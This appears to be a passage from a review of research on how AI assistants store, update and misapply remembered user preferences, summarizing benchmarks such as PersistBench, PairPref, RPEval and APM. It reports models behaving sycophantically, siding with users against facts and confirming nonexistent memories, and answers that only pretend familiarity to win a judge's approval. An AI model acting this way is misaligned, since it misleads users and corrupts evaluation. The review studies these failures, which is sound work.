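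All 25 models in the test were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong about a change, they picked the old preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, which suggests that finding the right passage wasn't their main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

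Some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable, though. Many chief executives enjoy Socratic discussion, for example. A language model invented each new preference along with the event, and only some of the histories contained later hints of that preference.

Li and colleagues also collected data from real people, and these suggest that an assistant shouldn't drop a preference just because something has happened in the user's life. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants described new experiences they had planned and rated six preferences that each might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that standard, any one of the six preferences had somewhere between a 6% and a 15% chance of changing:

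0.175 × 2/6 ≈ 6%

0.175 × 5/6 ≈ 15%

A new job might change more than a typical planned experience. But if these rates are roughly right, an assistant that discarded the old preference after every event would usually be wrong. It would do better to keep the note but trust it less.

### Recording the source, scope and date

One remedy is to save the details that compression tends to remove. Sun and colleagues recommend marking each note as stated, as inferred with a link to the evidence, or as generated without evidence. They would have an assistant treat any inference without a link as a hypothesis. For the woman with the lasagne, an assistant could build the note in five steps:

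1. It writes the claim no more strongly than the evidence allows, for example "may cook vegan food for guests".
2. It records the source as inferred from one recipe request, with a link to the message. If she later says what she eats, her statement replaces the inference.
3. It limits the scope to meals with Ana, so the note doesn't apply to restaurants in Lisbon.
4. It adds the date, so that the note can count for less as it ages.
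5. It marks the note as active, and changes this to superseded or retracted if she changes her mind or asks the assistant to stop using it.

Saving a note's date may not be enough, because models don't reliably compare it with today's. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested models on conversations that resumed 30 or 120 days after a planned event. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given both dates and asked about them directly, it answered all 70 questions correctly. In ordinary conversation, it wrote about the past event as if it were still to come in 21 of 25 replies. Supplying information about the dates reduced this to 11 of 25 in one version of the test and to none of 37 in another. Software could calculate a note's age and add a label such as "eight months old".

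Keeping superseded notes is also risky, because a model may still follow them. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from preferring visual material to preferring reading, and a later message mentions the visual preference as no longer current. Moving that mention closer to the question made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, give the old preference in 36.7% of answers, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave it, so this may mostly be a problem for weak models.

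### The jasmine tea test

Lu and colleagues' system, HabitusMem, stores notes with four fields: claim, evidence, scope and status. A small model called the writer reads the user's past conversations and the new request, then writes notes relevant to that request. A larger model, the agent, answers using only those notes and the request. The writer makes new notes from the original conversations for each request, so a bad note doesn't automatically carry over to the next answer. This takes about 17 seconds of computing time per request, and the writer can't read all of a very long history.

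The researchers tested the notes with pairs of short histories that differ in one detail. In one pair, the user first says, "I've really gotten into jasmine tea lately." In the first version, the user later buys more of the tea and loves it. In the second, the user buys it as a birthday present for a sister, who loves it. The user then asks what to pick up for themselves at the weekend. The agent can suggest jasmine tea, something completely new, whatever is on sale, or asking a friend. The researchers count the tea as the correct answer in the first version and something new as the correct answer in the second.

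The test covered ten topics and included other pairs about preferences that apply only in some situations or that the user has since changed. The researchers also trained a second writer to produce the same notes without the evidence, scope and status fields.

| What the history contains | Notes with fields, Qwen agent | Notes with fields, DeepSeek agent | Plain notes, Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
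| User bought the item for themselves | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| User bought it for a sister | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Preference holds only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| User replaced the preference with a new one | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| User withdrew the preference | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The gift result is very poor mostly because of the answer key. All ten sets of notes recorded that the item was a birthday gift for the user's sister. But the user had also said they were into jasmine tea, and buying some for a sister doesn't make that untrue. Suggesting the tea is therefore sensible in both versions. Lu and colleagues accept that the key is strict and that the result doesn't show a failure to attribute the gift correctly. Removing the user's opening remark about jasmine tea would make the test fairer.

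The results for withdrawn preferences are more worrying. The writer marked the preference as retracted in all ten cases, but the agents used it anyway in most of them. Lu and colleagues argue for marking a preference instead of deleting it, since an agent can't recognize and avoid a preference it has no record of. Deletion may be safer when agents ignore the mark this often, although an assistant that can search the old chats might infer the preference again.

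When a note applied only in some situations, the outcome depended on which model used it. Every such note included the condition, but the DeepSeek agent followed the condition in only two cases out of ten.

The extra fields slightly raised accuracy on the 5,000 multiple-choice questions, by 1.3 points for the Qwen agent and 1.9 for the DeepSeek agent. They made no clear difference when the agents had to complete tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. Writing the notes for the particular request mattered far more. Without it, the Qwen agent's accuracy on the questions fell from 54% to 40%.

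### Keeping several explanations open

A note can also hold competing explanations. HabitusMem describes the support for each claim in words, but a calculation shows what an assistant could gain by keeping probabilities. After the lasagne request, there was a 24% chance that the woman was vegan. Suppose the other possibilities are that she cooks vegan food only for guests (46%) and that she likes it but eats everything (30%).

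Next she asks for a vegan lunch for one. Suppose a vegan would ask for this with probability 0.5, someone who likes vegan food with probability 0.2, and someone who cooks it only for guests with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule, now with three explanations instead of two, gives:

P(vegan | both requests) = (0.24 × 0.5) / (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

Then she asks for a chicken recipe, which is again thirty times as likely from someone who isn't vegan.

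| What the assistant has seen | Vegan | Cooks vegan food only for guests | Likes vegan food but eats everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a vegan lasagne | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| Then a vegan lunch for one | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| Then a chicken recipe | 5% | 13% | 82% |

If the assistant had saved only the most likely explanation after the second request, it would have written "User is vegan" and been unable to explain the request for chicken. Because it kept all three explanations, it can shift most of the probability to the third after the chicken request and keep suggesting vegan dishes without excluding non-vegan ones.

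## When a real preference is applied to the wrong request

An accurate, current note about a user can still mislead an assistant, because the user's request may concern something else. Suppose a vegan user asks for a restaurant for her father's birthday and mentions that he loves steak. An assistant that lists only vegan restaurants has misjudged what she wants from this answer.

Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. In one case of over-personalization, a user asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion's next message reminded them not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user said. Other users complained of the opposite, which researchers call under-personalization. Things they had deliberately told the companion never affected its answers. Most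 remedies for one error increase the other.

### The moody cat

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose stored preference is for a lively home full of people, with frequent small reunions. The user writes that their cat has been a bit moody and asks for Valentine's Day gift ideas for it. The request has nothing to do with parties, but the model's answer drifts towards a party style.

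To find out why, the researchers looked at token probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The researchers marked the words in the note that had nothing to do with the cat, such as "reunion", "lively" and "atmosphere", and compared how probable they were in the model's answer with and without the note in the prompt. Adding the note raised their probabilities sharply from close to zero. Feng and colleagues call this attraction bias, a model's tendency to reuse and extend the words and style already in its prompt, relevant or not.

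Broader evidence of this effect comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which tested simple questions with a sentence or a random word in front of them. Putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, for example, made "Promotion" a more probable answer. Inserted words that began with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times as likely. The effect can also be useful. Llama 3.1 tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

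Even if a word's probability rises a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the model will usually write something else at any given point. But a list of gift ideas has hundreds of such points, and once the model writes "lively", that word can influence the ones after it. Niu and colleagues tested small, older models and measured single words. Their result explains stray party words better than it explains why a model would build a whole answer around a note.

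### Ignore, support or dominate

Feng and colleagues built a test called RPEval to see how often models misapply preferences. Each item pairs a stored preference with a request and a label for how much the preference should influence the answer. If someone asks about a holiday meal, the model should ignore their habit of eating fast food on weekdays. It can use their liking for spicy food to support the answer, though general suggestions are welcome too. Vegetarianism should dominate, since recommending a steakhouse would be useless.

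GPT-4.1 generated the items, and people checked a test set of 953. Models had to choose the right label for some items and write a full answer to others. The prompt included an instruction to consider whether the preference was appropriate.

| | Chose "ignore" when that was right | Wrote an answer that ignored it | Wrote an answer that followed a dominant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | – | – |
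| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 38% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 4% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 8% | 100% |

The three larger models used the preference in nearly every answer, which was right only when the preference applied to the request. For example, when a user who liked challenging routes asked for a family-friendly drive with children, GPT-4.1 suggested three kilometres of gravel road and a hike on a wild stretch of the Great Wall.

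Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The models' written answers fit that claim, but their label choices don't, because the smallest model did worst at choosing "ignore". The comparison with people also slightly favors people, since the researchers dropped items where a human checker kept disagreeing with the label.

### Irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy

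In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) divide over-personalization into three kinds. Irrelevance means bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. Repetition means giving much the same answer to different questions because each answer returns to the same memory. Sycophancy means siding with the user against the facts, including confirming memories that don't exist. Their test has 1,700 questions based on the long conversations of 20 users. Some are bait questions that sound related to the user's interests but are not about the user. For example, a vegan who asks how cheesemakers age Parmesan may just be curious.

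In tests of six models with four memory systems, every combination scored between 26% and 61% lower than the same model without memory. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 with no memory, 78 with a system that searches past conversations, and 38 with one that writes summaries of the user.

Some of that drop is inevitable, because an assistant with no notes has nothing to bring up. The differences between memory systems are more informative. With GPT-4o mini, a system called MemOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, against 49% for simple search, but it scored worse on over-personalization (42 against 56). The systems also retrieved notes for questions that had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its prompt), relative to length, as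 the question. That weighting doesn't prove that the notes caused the errors.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds two tests. One measures whether an assistant stops basing recommendations on the same preference after using it several times, and the other measures whether it brings up private information in the wrong setting.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with 4 to 16 notes about a user and a new question. In the 200 cross-domain cases, a note about one part of the user's life could distort an answer about another, as when notes about school affected medical advice. In the 200 sycophancy cases, the notes recorded the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise, and the question had an answer that didn't depend on them. The other 100 cases checked whether models used notes that were helpful. The median failure rate was 53% on cross-domain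 cases and 97.8% on sycophancy cases.

| Model | Cross-domain failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

GPT-4o often failed to use its notes at all, so its low cross-domain rate is weak evidence that it could tell which notes were relevant. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful notes and still kept most of the others out of unrelated answers.

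These rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. A search program had looked for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the cases are hard by design. A model also fails a case if any one of three answers is bad. If all the cases were equally hard, a model that failed 22% of the time on a single answer would fail 53% of the cases:

1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

Because cases vary in difficulty, the single-answer failure rate behind the cross-domain median lies between 22% and 53%. The notes seem to cause many of these failures. Randomly swapping notes between cases made cross-domain failures 2 to 12 times rarer, and removing the notes also cut sycophancy substantially.

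### One request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests each preference in two situations, so a model can't do well by always ignoring its memory, as it could on a test of misuse alone, or by always using it, as it could on a test of memory alone. In one example, a user who wants mouth-numbingly hot food asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone at a noodle place. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user has the same preference both times, but it should guide only the first answer.

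There are 1,227 such pairs. The measure, selectivity, is a difference between two rates:

selectivity = use where the preference fits − use where it does not

A model that always uses the preference scores 0, as does one that never uses it, and a perfect model scores 100. In one version of the test, models choose from four ready-made replies. In the other, they write their own, and an LLM judge rates how much each answer relies on the preference.

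| Model | Use where it fits, choosing | Use where it doesn't, choosing | Selectivity, choosing | Selectivity, writing | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 1.5 | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 57.6 | 6.8 | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 10.9 | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 56.6 | 3.3 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 14.0 | 18.3% |
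| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 53.5 | 10.7 | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 51.3 | 8.3 | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

Most of these models can tell the two situations apart when choosing between ready-made replies, but rarely do so when writing their own. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it put the preference into both of its written answers 72% to 92% of the time. One possible reason is that the ready-made replies include an example of a good answer without the preference, while a model writing its own has to come up with one.

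Some of the failures are debatable. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to a better coffee shop. The judge marked this as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome it. The response also suggests a cause other than attraction bias. The model may treat a preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it.

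The situations seem mostly sound. After the researchers had revised about a quarter of them, two people checked 200 pairs, and both agreed with the intended contrast in 180. Nobody checked the judge's scoring of the written answers, so the last two columns are less certain than the others.

### When short answers leave out a warning

A preference about style can also change what a user learns. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, added one line to an assistant's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", and then asked it about 100 everyday decisions. Each decision has two or three critical items that the user needs to know. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, and needs to know that it gives off carbon monoxide and must stay well away from the house.

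With no preference for short answers in memory, 4% to 16% of answers left out a critical item. Adding that preference raised the rate for all five models, and 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who asks for short answers presumably wants less detail but still wants the safety information.

Most of the effect comes from answer length. Across several notes of this kind, answers with a note were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item than answers without one, but only 3 points more likely when the answers were the same length. Short answers can still be safe. On the generator question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 23 words to recommend a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

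Twenty of the decisions depend on the user's own values, such as whether to travel to Edinburgh by train or plane with two young children. Without the preference, models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With it, the share was 38% for Gemini, 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 15% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 10% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 3% for GPT-6 Luna. Gemini told the family to take the train, partly to reduce their carbon footprint, which they hadn't mentioned.

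Notes the assistants wrote themselves had a weaker effect. In a chat about something unrelated, such as organizing a garage, a user said they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. All five models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of them later missed more critical items than they did with no note. But only DeepSeek clearly missed more than it did after the same chat without the remark.

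Cahyono tested two fixes under stronger pressure: notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the prompt included a request to keep it simple. One fix told the model never to leave out information that could change the decision, and to mention any details it did leave out. The other had the model first list the points the user must know, without seeing the user's profile, and then write a simple answer containing them. The table gives the share of answers that missed a critical item.

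| Model | No preference | Short answers preferred | Stronger pressure | With the instruction | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 17% |

The instruction mainly made models flag that something was missing. The list restored more of the content but required one extra call to the model.

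These are inexpensive models. Other models wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer. It is also unclear how much harm the gaps would do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in memory. But Luna could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, and a person who has never used a generator might not be able to.

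### Sorting and filtering the notes

Assistants often receive their notes about a user as one undivided list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the list under headings such as health, finance and employment and changed nothing else. They tested this on the PersistBench cases with seven models, once with eleven fixed headings and once with a classifier that could add its own headings, such as "family".

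Filtering removes notes before the model sees them. A common method turns the request and each note into vectors and keeps the notes whose similarity to the request is above a threshold. Hannoon and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.5. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 0.6, and also had a language model pick the notes. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Cross-domain failures | Failures to use a helpful note |
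|---|---|---|
| Fixed headings | −5.7 | +1.1 |
| Headings the classifier can add to | −8.8 | −2.6 |
| Similarity above 0.5 | −31.8 | +48.0 |
| Similarity above 0.6 | −50 | +77 |
| A language model picks the notes | −19 | +8 |

The stricter threshold eliminated cross-domain failures, but the assistants failed to use helpful notes 97% of the time, which made their memory almost useless. Headings have almost no downside but achieve little, since about 47% of cross-domain cases still failed with the better version of the headings. Neither headings nor having a language model select the notes reduced sycophancy much.

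Headings work best when a note and a request belong to clearly different parts of life. They wouldn't help with the father's birthday dinner, because the woman's diet and the restaurant both belong under food.

Similarity has the same weakness, since it measures whether two texts share a topic. In RPEval, similarity alone predicted the right label 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels. In PairPref, a classifier labelled the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. When the classifier was used separately to decide whether the preference should be applied, it labelled the preference applicable in 88% of the situations where it fitted and 25% of those where it didn't. The difference between those rates, called selectivity, was 62.7 points, close to the best score in the table of models. Checking whether a note applies, and not only whether it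 is relevant, may therefore help, but a model would still have to follow that decision when it writes.

Lu, Wu and Zhang added a warning to the prompt that a preference can be true without applying to the request. When Claude Opus 5 chose between replies, the warning cut its misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also cut proper use from 76.4% to 67.6%. Selectivity, the gap between the two, hardly changed (64.9 points before, 64.0 after), because the model had become more reluctant to use preferences at all. Grok 4.6 did become more selective, with its gap rising from 17.7 to 30.6 points. In written answers, five models still used the preference both where it applied and where it didn't in 54% to 86% of pairs.

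### What the user would have written

RP-Reasoner, a method that Feng and colleagues developed alongside RPEval, treats the wording of a request as evidence. It asks what this user would have written if the preference had been meant to apply. Someone who wanted a cat present suited to a house full of guests would probably have mentioned the guests. The method rests on Bayes' rule:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

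Here q is the request, m is the stored memory, and i is the role the user intends the preference to play (ignore, support or dominate). ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that a user with this intention would phrase the request this way, and the second is the prior.

With invented numbers and only two intentions, suppose lively gatherings matter to 30% of this user's gift requests. When they matter, there is a 5% chance that the user would write only about a moody cat. When they don't, the chance is 50%. Then:

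P(gatherings matter | request) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 4%

Language models can't supply such probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner uses rankings. A model ranks the three intentions by how close the real request is to an ideal request for each one, then ranks them again by how plausible each is for this user. The method adds the two ranks and picks the intention with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. This is a coarse substitute for the formula, because a narrow lead counts as much as a large one. If the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two intentions, those two tie and the method picks one at random.

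The method still worked much better than a warning. The share of GPT-5's written answers that correctly ignored a preference rose from 7% to 72%, and the model still used every preference that applied. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 2% to 72% at ignoring preferences correctly, but fell from 100% to 94% at using those that applied. The small Qwen2.5-7B had a larger decline, falling from 94% to 78% at using preferences that applied while improving from 46% to 78% at ignoring them correctly when they didn't. The method needs about twice as much computation as having a model reason step by step once.

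The results are weaker when an assistant has many notes about a user, as it does with real users. When a prompt contained three to eight preferences that were all irrelevant, GPT-5 with RP-Reasoner ignored all of them in 55% of its answers, up from none. When some applied and others didn't, it handled all of them correctly in only 4%, up from 1%. Feng and colleagues report that the method fixed about 80% of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant. But an ordinary prompt handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, against 73% for RP-Reasoner, so only part of the 80% came from the method itself.

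The reasoning also depends on what users expect the assistant to remember. A vegan may ask for a dinner menu without mentioning her diet because she expects the assistant to remember it. The method could then treat her diet as irrelevant because she didn't mention it, unless the second ranking corrects the error.

For such doubtful cases, Guo and colleagues' prompt for companions tells the model to check whether a memory is still valid, permitted and useful for the present message. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without saying so, mention it, or ask the user first. Two LLM judges preferred the resulting answers by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points across five models, though the advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models. No users have compared the answers.

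## Tests that separate inference about a person from a good general answer

Two LLM judges approved of Guo and colleagues' prompt for AI companions, but LLM judges can give high marks to answers that involve no inference about the user. Such an answer may be good for anyone, follow a stereotype, or merely sound as if it came from someone who knows the user well.

### Answers that only sound personal

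Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested how a familiar tone affects ratings of an answer's quality and personalization. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, 100 requests from a collection of chatbot conversations. In one version, they told it to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. In another, they only asked for warmth. An LLM judge then rated the answers. When rating personalization, the judge had either no information about the user, a random set of traits, or an invented persona.

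| Answer | Quality | Personalization, judge has no information | Personalization, judge has traits | Personalization, judge has a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Much smaller model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The judge with a persona to check against scored answers that pretended to know the user at 1.78 for personalization, more than double the 0.81 for generic answers. Both scores are very low on a scale meant to run from 1 to 10, but a developer who looked only at the improvement would conclude that personalization had doubled. The judge with no information gave the answers that pretended familiarity 8.89, even though it rated them lower for quality.

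The last row shows a different problem. Neither model had any information about the user, yet the larger one got higher personalization scores in all three columns, presumably because it wrote better answers.

### Preferences that no stereotype predicts

APM, short for Arbitrary Preference Mapping, is a test in which such answers should earn nothing on average. It works in five steps:

1. Each simulated user has a writing style based on ten attributes, such as enthusiastic, anxious or verbose. An attribute is +1 if the user shows it, −1 if the user shows its opposite and 0 if it plays no part. In the main version, only one attribute is active.
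2. A language model rewrites ordinary requests in that style, and these become the user's history.
3. Ten response principles describe ways of answering, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. A hidden random mapping links each attribute to one principle, with a random sign. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid a casual tone in the next.
4. The system under test receives the history and a new request, but not the attributes or the mapping. It can learn from the scores that 4,000 training users give to sample answers, and then has to answer 1,000 new users.
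5. An LLM judge scores how strongly each answer follows each principle. The reward multiplies each score by the user's preference for that principle and adds up the results.

If a is the user's list of attributes, C the mapping and J the judge's scores for answer y, the reward is:

reward = sum over all principles j and attributes i of C(j,i) × a(i) × J(j,y)

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, however biased the judge is. The proof needs two conditions. Each entry of C must average zero across runs, and C must be independent of the user's attributes, the request and the answer. Independence allows the average of each product to be split into a product of averages:

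E[C(j,i) × a(i) × J(j,y)] = E[C(j,i)] × E[a(i) × J(j,y)] = 0 × E[a(i) × J(j,y)] = 0

Every term in the sum is zero on average, so the whole reward is too.

In an example with invented scores, a user is both enthusiastic and verbose. Enthusiasm determines whether the user wants persuasive answers, and verbosity whether they want casual ones. The judge gives a generic answer 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for casualness. An answer from a system that has worked out the user's preferences gets 9 on a principle the system tries to follow and 2 on one it tries to avoid.

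| What the user wants | Reward for the generic answer | Reward for the fitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive and casual | 8 + 3 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Persuasive, not casual | 8 − 3 = 5 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Casual, not persuasive | −8 + 3 = −5 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| Neither | −8 − 3 = −11 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Average | 0 | 7 |

If the judge overrated persuasive writing by one point, the generic answer would gain a point in the first two rows and lose one in the other two, so its average would stay at zero. A system that assumed enthusiastic people like persuasion would also gain nothing, because it would be wrong in half of the runs. MirageBench's counter-stereotypical personas also penalize stereotyped guesses, but they don't cancel a judge's biases in this way.

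The independence condition rules out systems trained on feedback from the current mapping. Such a system could score above zero without the history, because the new request is also in the user's style.

### What the systems managed to infer

Spohn and colleagues compared each system's answers with those of the same model without personalization. They divided the number of users for whom the personalized answer scored higher by the number for whom it scored lower, so a ratio of 1 means no benefit.

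| Method | What it does with the history | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A classifier picks one style instruction, such as "be persuasive" | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Retrieval of examples | Finds three similar users and shows the model their best- and worst-scoring answers | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Retrieval of summaries | Finds three similar users and describes what they liked | 1.16 | 0.98 |
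| Soft prompt | Turns the history into a vector and puts it before the request | – | 1.00 |
| Routing with the true preference | Nothing, because the researchers supply the right instruction | 2.88 | 1.64 |

A ratio of 1.79 means that the personalized answer won for about 64% of users, excluding ties. Even with the right instruction, Qwen's answer won for only 74%. Answers to many requests, such as short factual questions, can't vary much in style, and a generic answer sometimes suits a user by chance. Routing improved with more evidence, with the ratio rising from 1.52 with one earlier conversation to 2.21 with four. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age bias by 14 percentage points.

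APM's main limitation is that real preferences are not arbitrary. Someone who writes casually may well like casual answers, and an assistant that assumed so might be right more often than not, but that doesn't count toward its APM score. A high score shows that a system can learn an unfamiliar link between writing style and preference when it has feedback from thousands of users, much more than a new assistant would have. Real users might still like the answers of a system that scores low. APM also covers only style, and its preferences apply to every request, so it can't detect over-personalization.

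### Taking the history away

Another test for real inference is to change the user's history and keep everything else the same. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people watch videos and buy products. A model receives a user's search, a record of what the user previously watched, viewed and bought, and about 14 products the user looked at before buying one of them. It has to identify the product the user bought. Some searches are early and vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and others are late and specific, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

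With vague searches, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased product first in 95.9% of cases when the alternatives were random, and in 25.6% when they were products the user had considered. Random alternatives make the test easy because a model can usually find the one product that matches the search without any information about the user.

The user's history contributes little even to the 25.6%. The table shows how often each system ranked the purchase first among the products the user had considered.

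| System | Vague search, no history | Vague search, with history | Specific search, no history | Specific search, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| UniSAR | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |

UniSAR is a recommender trained on data from the platform. Without a user's history, it did much worse than the language models, but it gained far more from having one. If the test had reported only the results with a history, the three systems would have looked about equally good on vague searches.

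A history might also help just by adding shopping details to the prompt, even if it came from another user. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave models a different user's history of the same length, which they call a counterfactual history. In this test, the models chose between the purchase and one alternative at a time, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No history | Another user's history | The user's own history |
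|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 68.5% | 79.5% |

Only the user's own history helped. A counterfactual history can also be the same user's history with one detail changed. The jasmine tea test, for example, changes who the tea was for to show whether a model responds to that detail.

A purchase is an imperfect measure of what someone wanted, because it also depends on what the platform ranked highly and what was in stock. People who tried 100 of the vague searches ranked the purchased item first in 34% of them, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. The histories therefore leave even a careful reader with a lot of uncertainty.

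### When another user's history changes the subject

Another user's history differs in subject matter as well as in taste. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a task where a small model sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user's history.

| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
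| A mixture of other users' articles, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| None, for a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, for a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had learned about individuals. Training with the user's own history raised the score by only 2.3 points over training without any history. Most of the 10.1 points came from subject matter. With the articles replaced by just their category labels, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points.

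The two rows without a history also differ. A model trained with histories does worse without them, so removing them only at test time makes histories look more valuable than they are. This matters less for an ordinary assistant, which often has to answer without notes.

Using a person's own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by 3.2 points for users whose data the model had trained on. For new users the gain was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although swapping in a random user's history still lowered the score by 7.9 points. A model's score can therefore drop sharply under a random swap even when the person's own history gives little or no measurable gain over a similar user's. The study covers one old task with very short histories, so the size of the effect may not carry over to assistants.

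The same doubt applies to part of the APeB result. Another user's history was only slightly worse than none, so the user's own history helped. But the comparison didn't include a similar shopper's history, which might have helped just as much. In that case the models would have been using something like the average tastes of people who shop for the same things.

### Popularity baselines and random test data

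Recommender researchers check for personalization by comparing a model with a standard popularity baseline, which recommends the same popular items to everyone. In the television study by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, ranking by popularity alone achieved about four-fifths of the best model's improvement over a random order, so only the remaining fifth was evidence of personalization.

For an assistant, the equivalent is an answer written without the user's history. *LUNAR* (2026), a test based on logs of user behaviour, compares such an answer with a personalized one. An LLM judge, not told which is which, rates how well each answer covers the user's specific needs and how deeply it uses the evidence about the user. A generic answer can hardly score higher on those measures, so the comparison doesn't show which answer the user would prefer.

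Chen and colleagues report that recommenders show popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Clicks from such a system therefore make a popularity baseline look like a better guide to taste than it is. Propensity correction can reduce this error, but data on randomly chosen items, like the LaunchCast songs, avoid it more directly.

APM also uses randomness, but it generates the tastes themselves at random, whereas the LaunchCast study recorded real ones. For an assistant, the closest equivalent to the LaunchCast study is to show real users answers generated with and without memory and ask which they prefer.

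### What 87 people preferred

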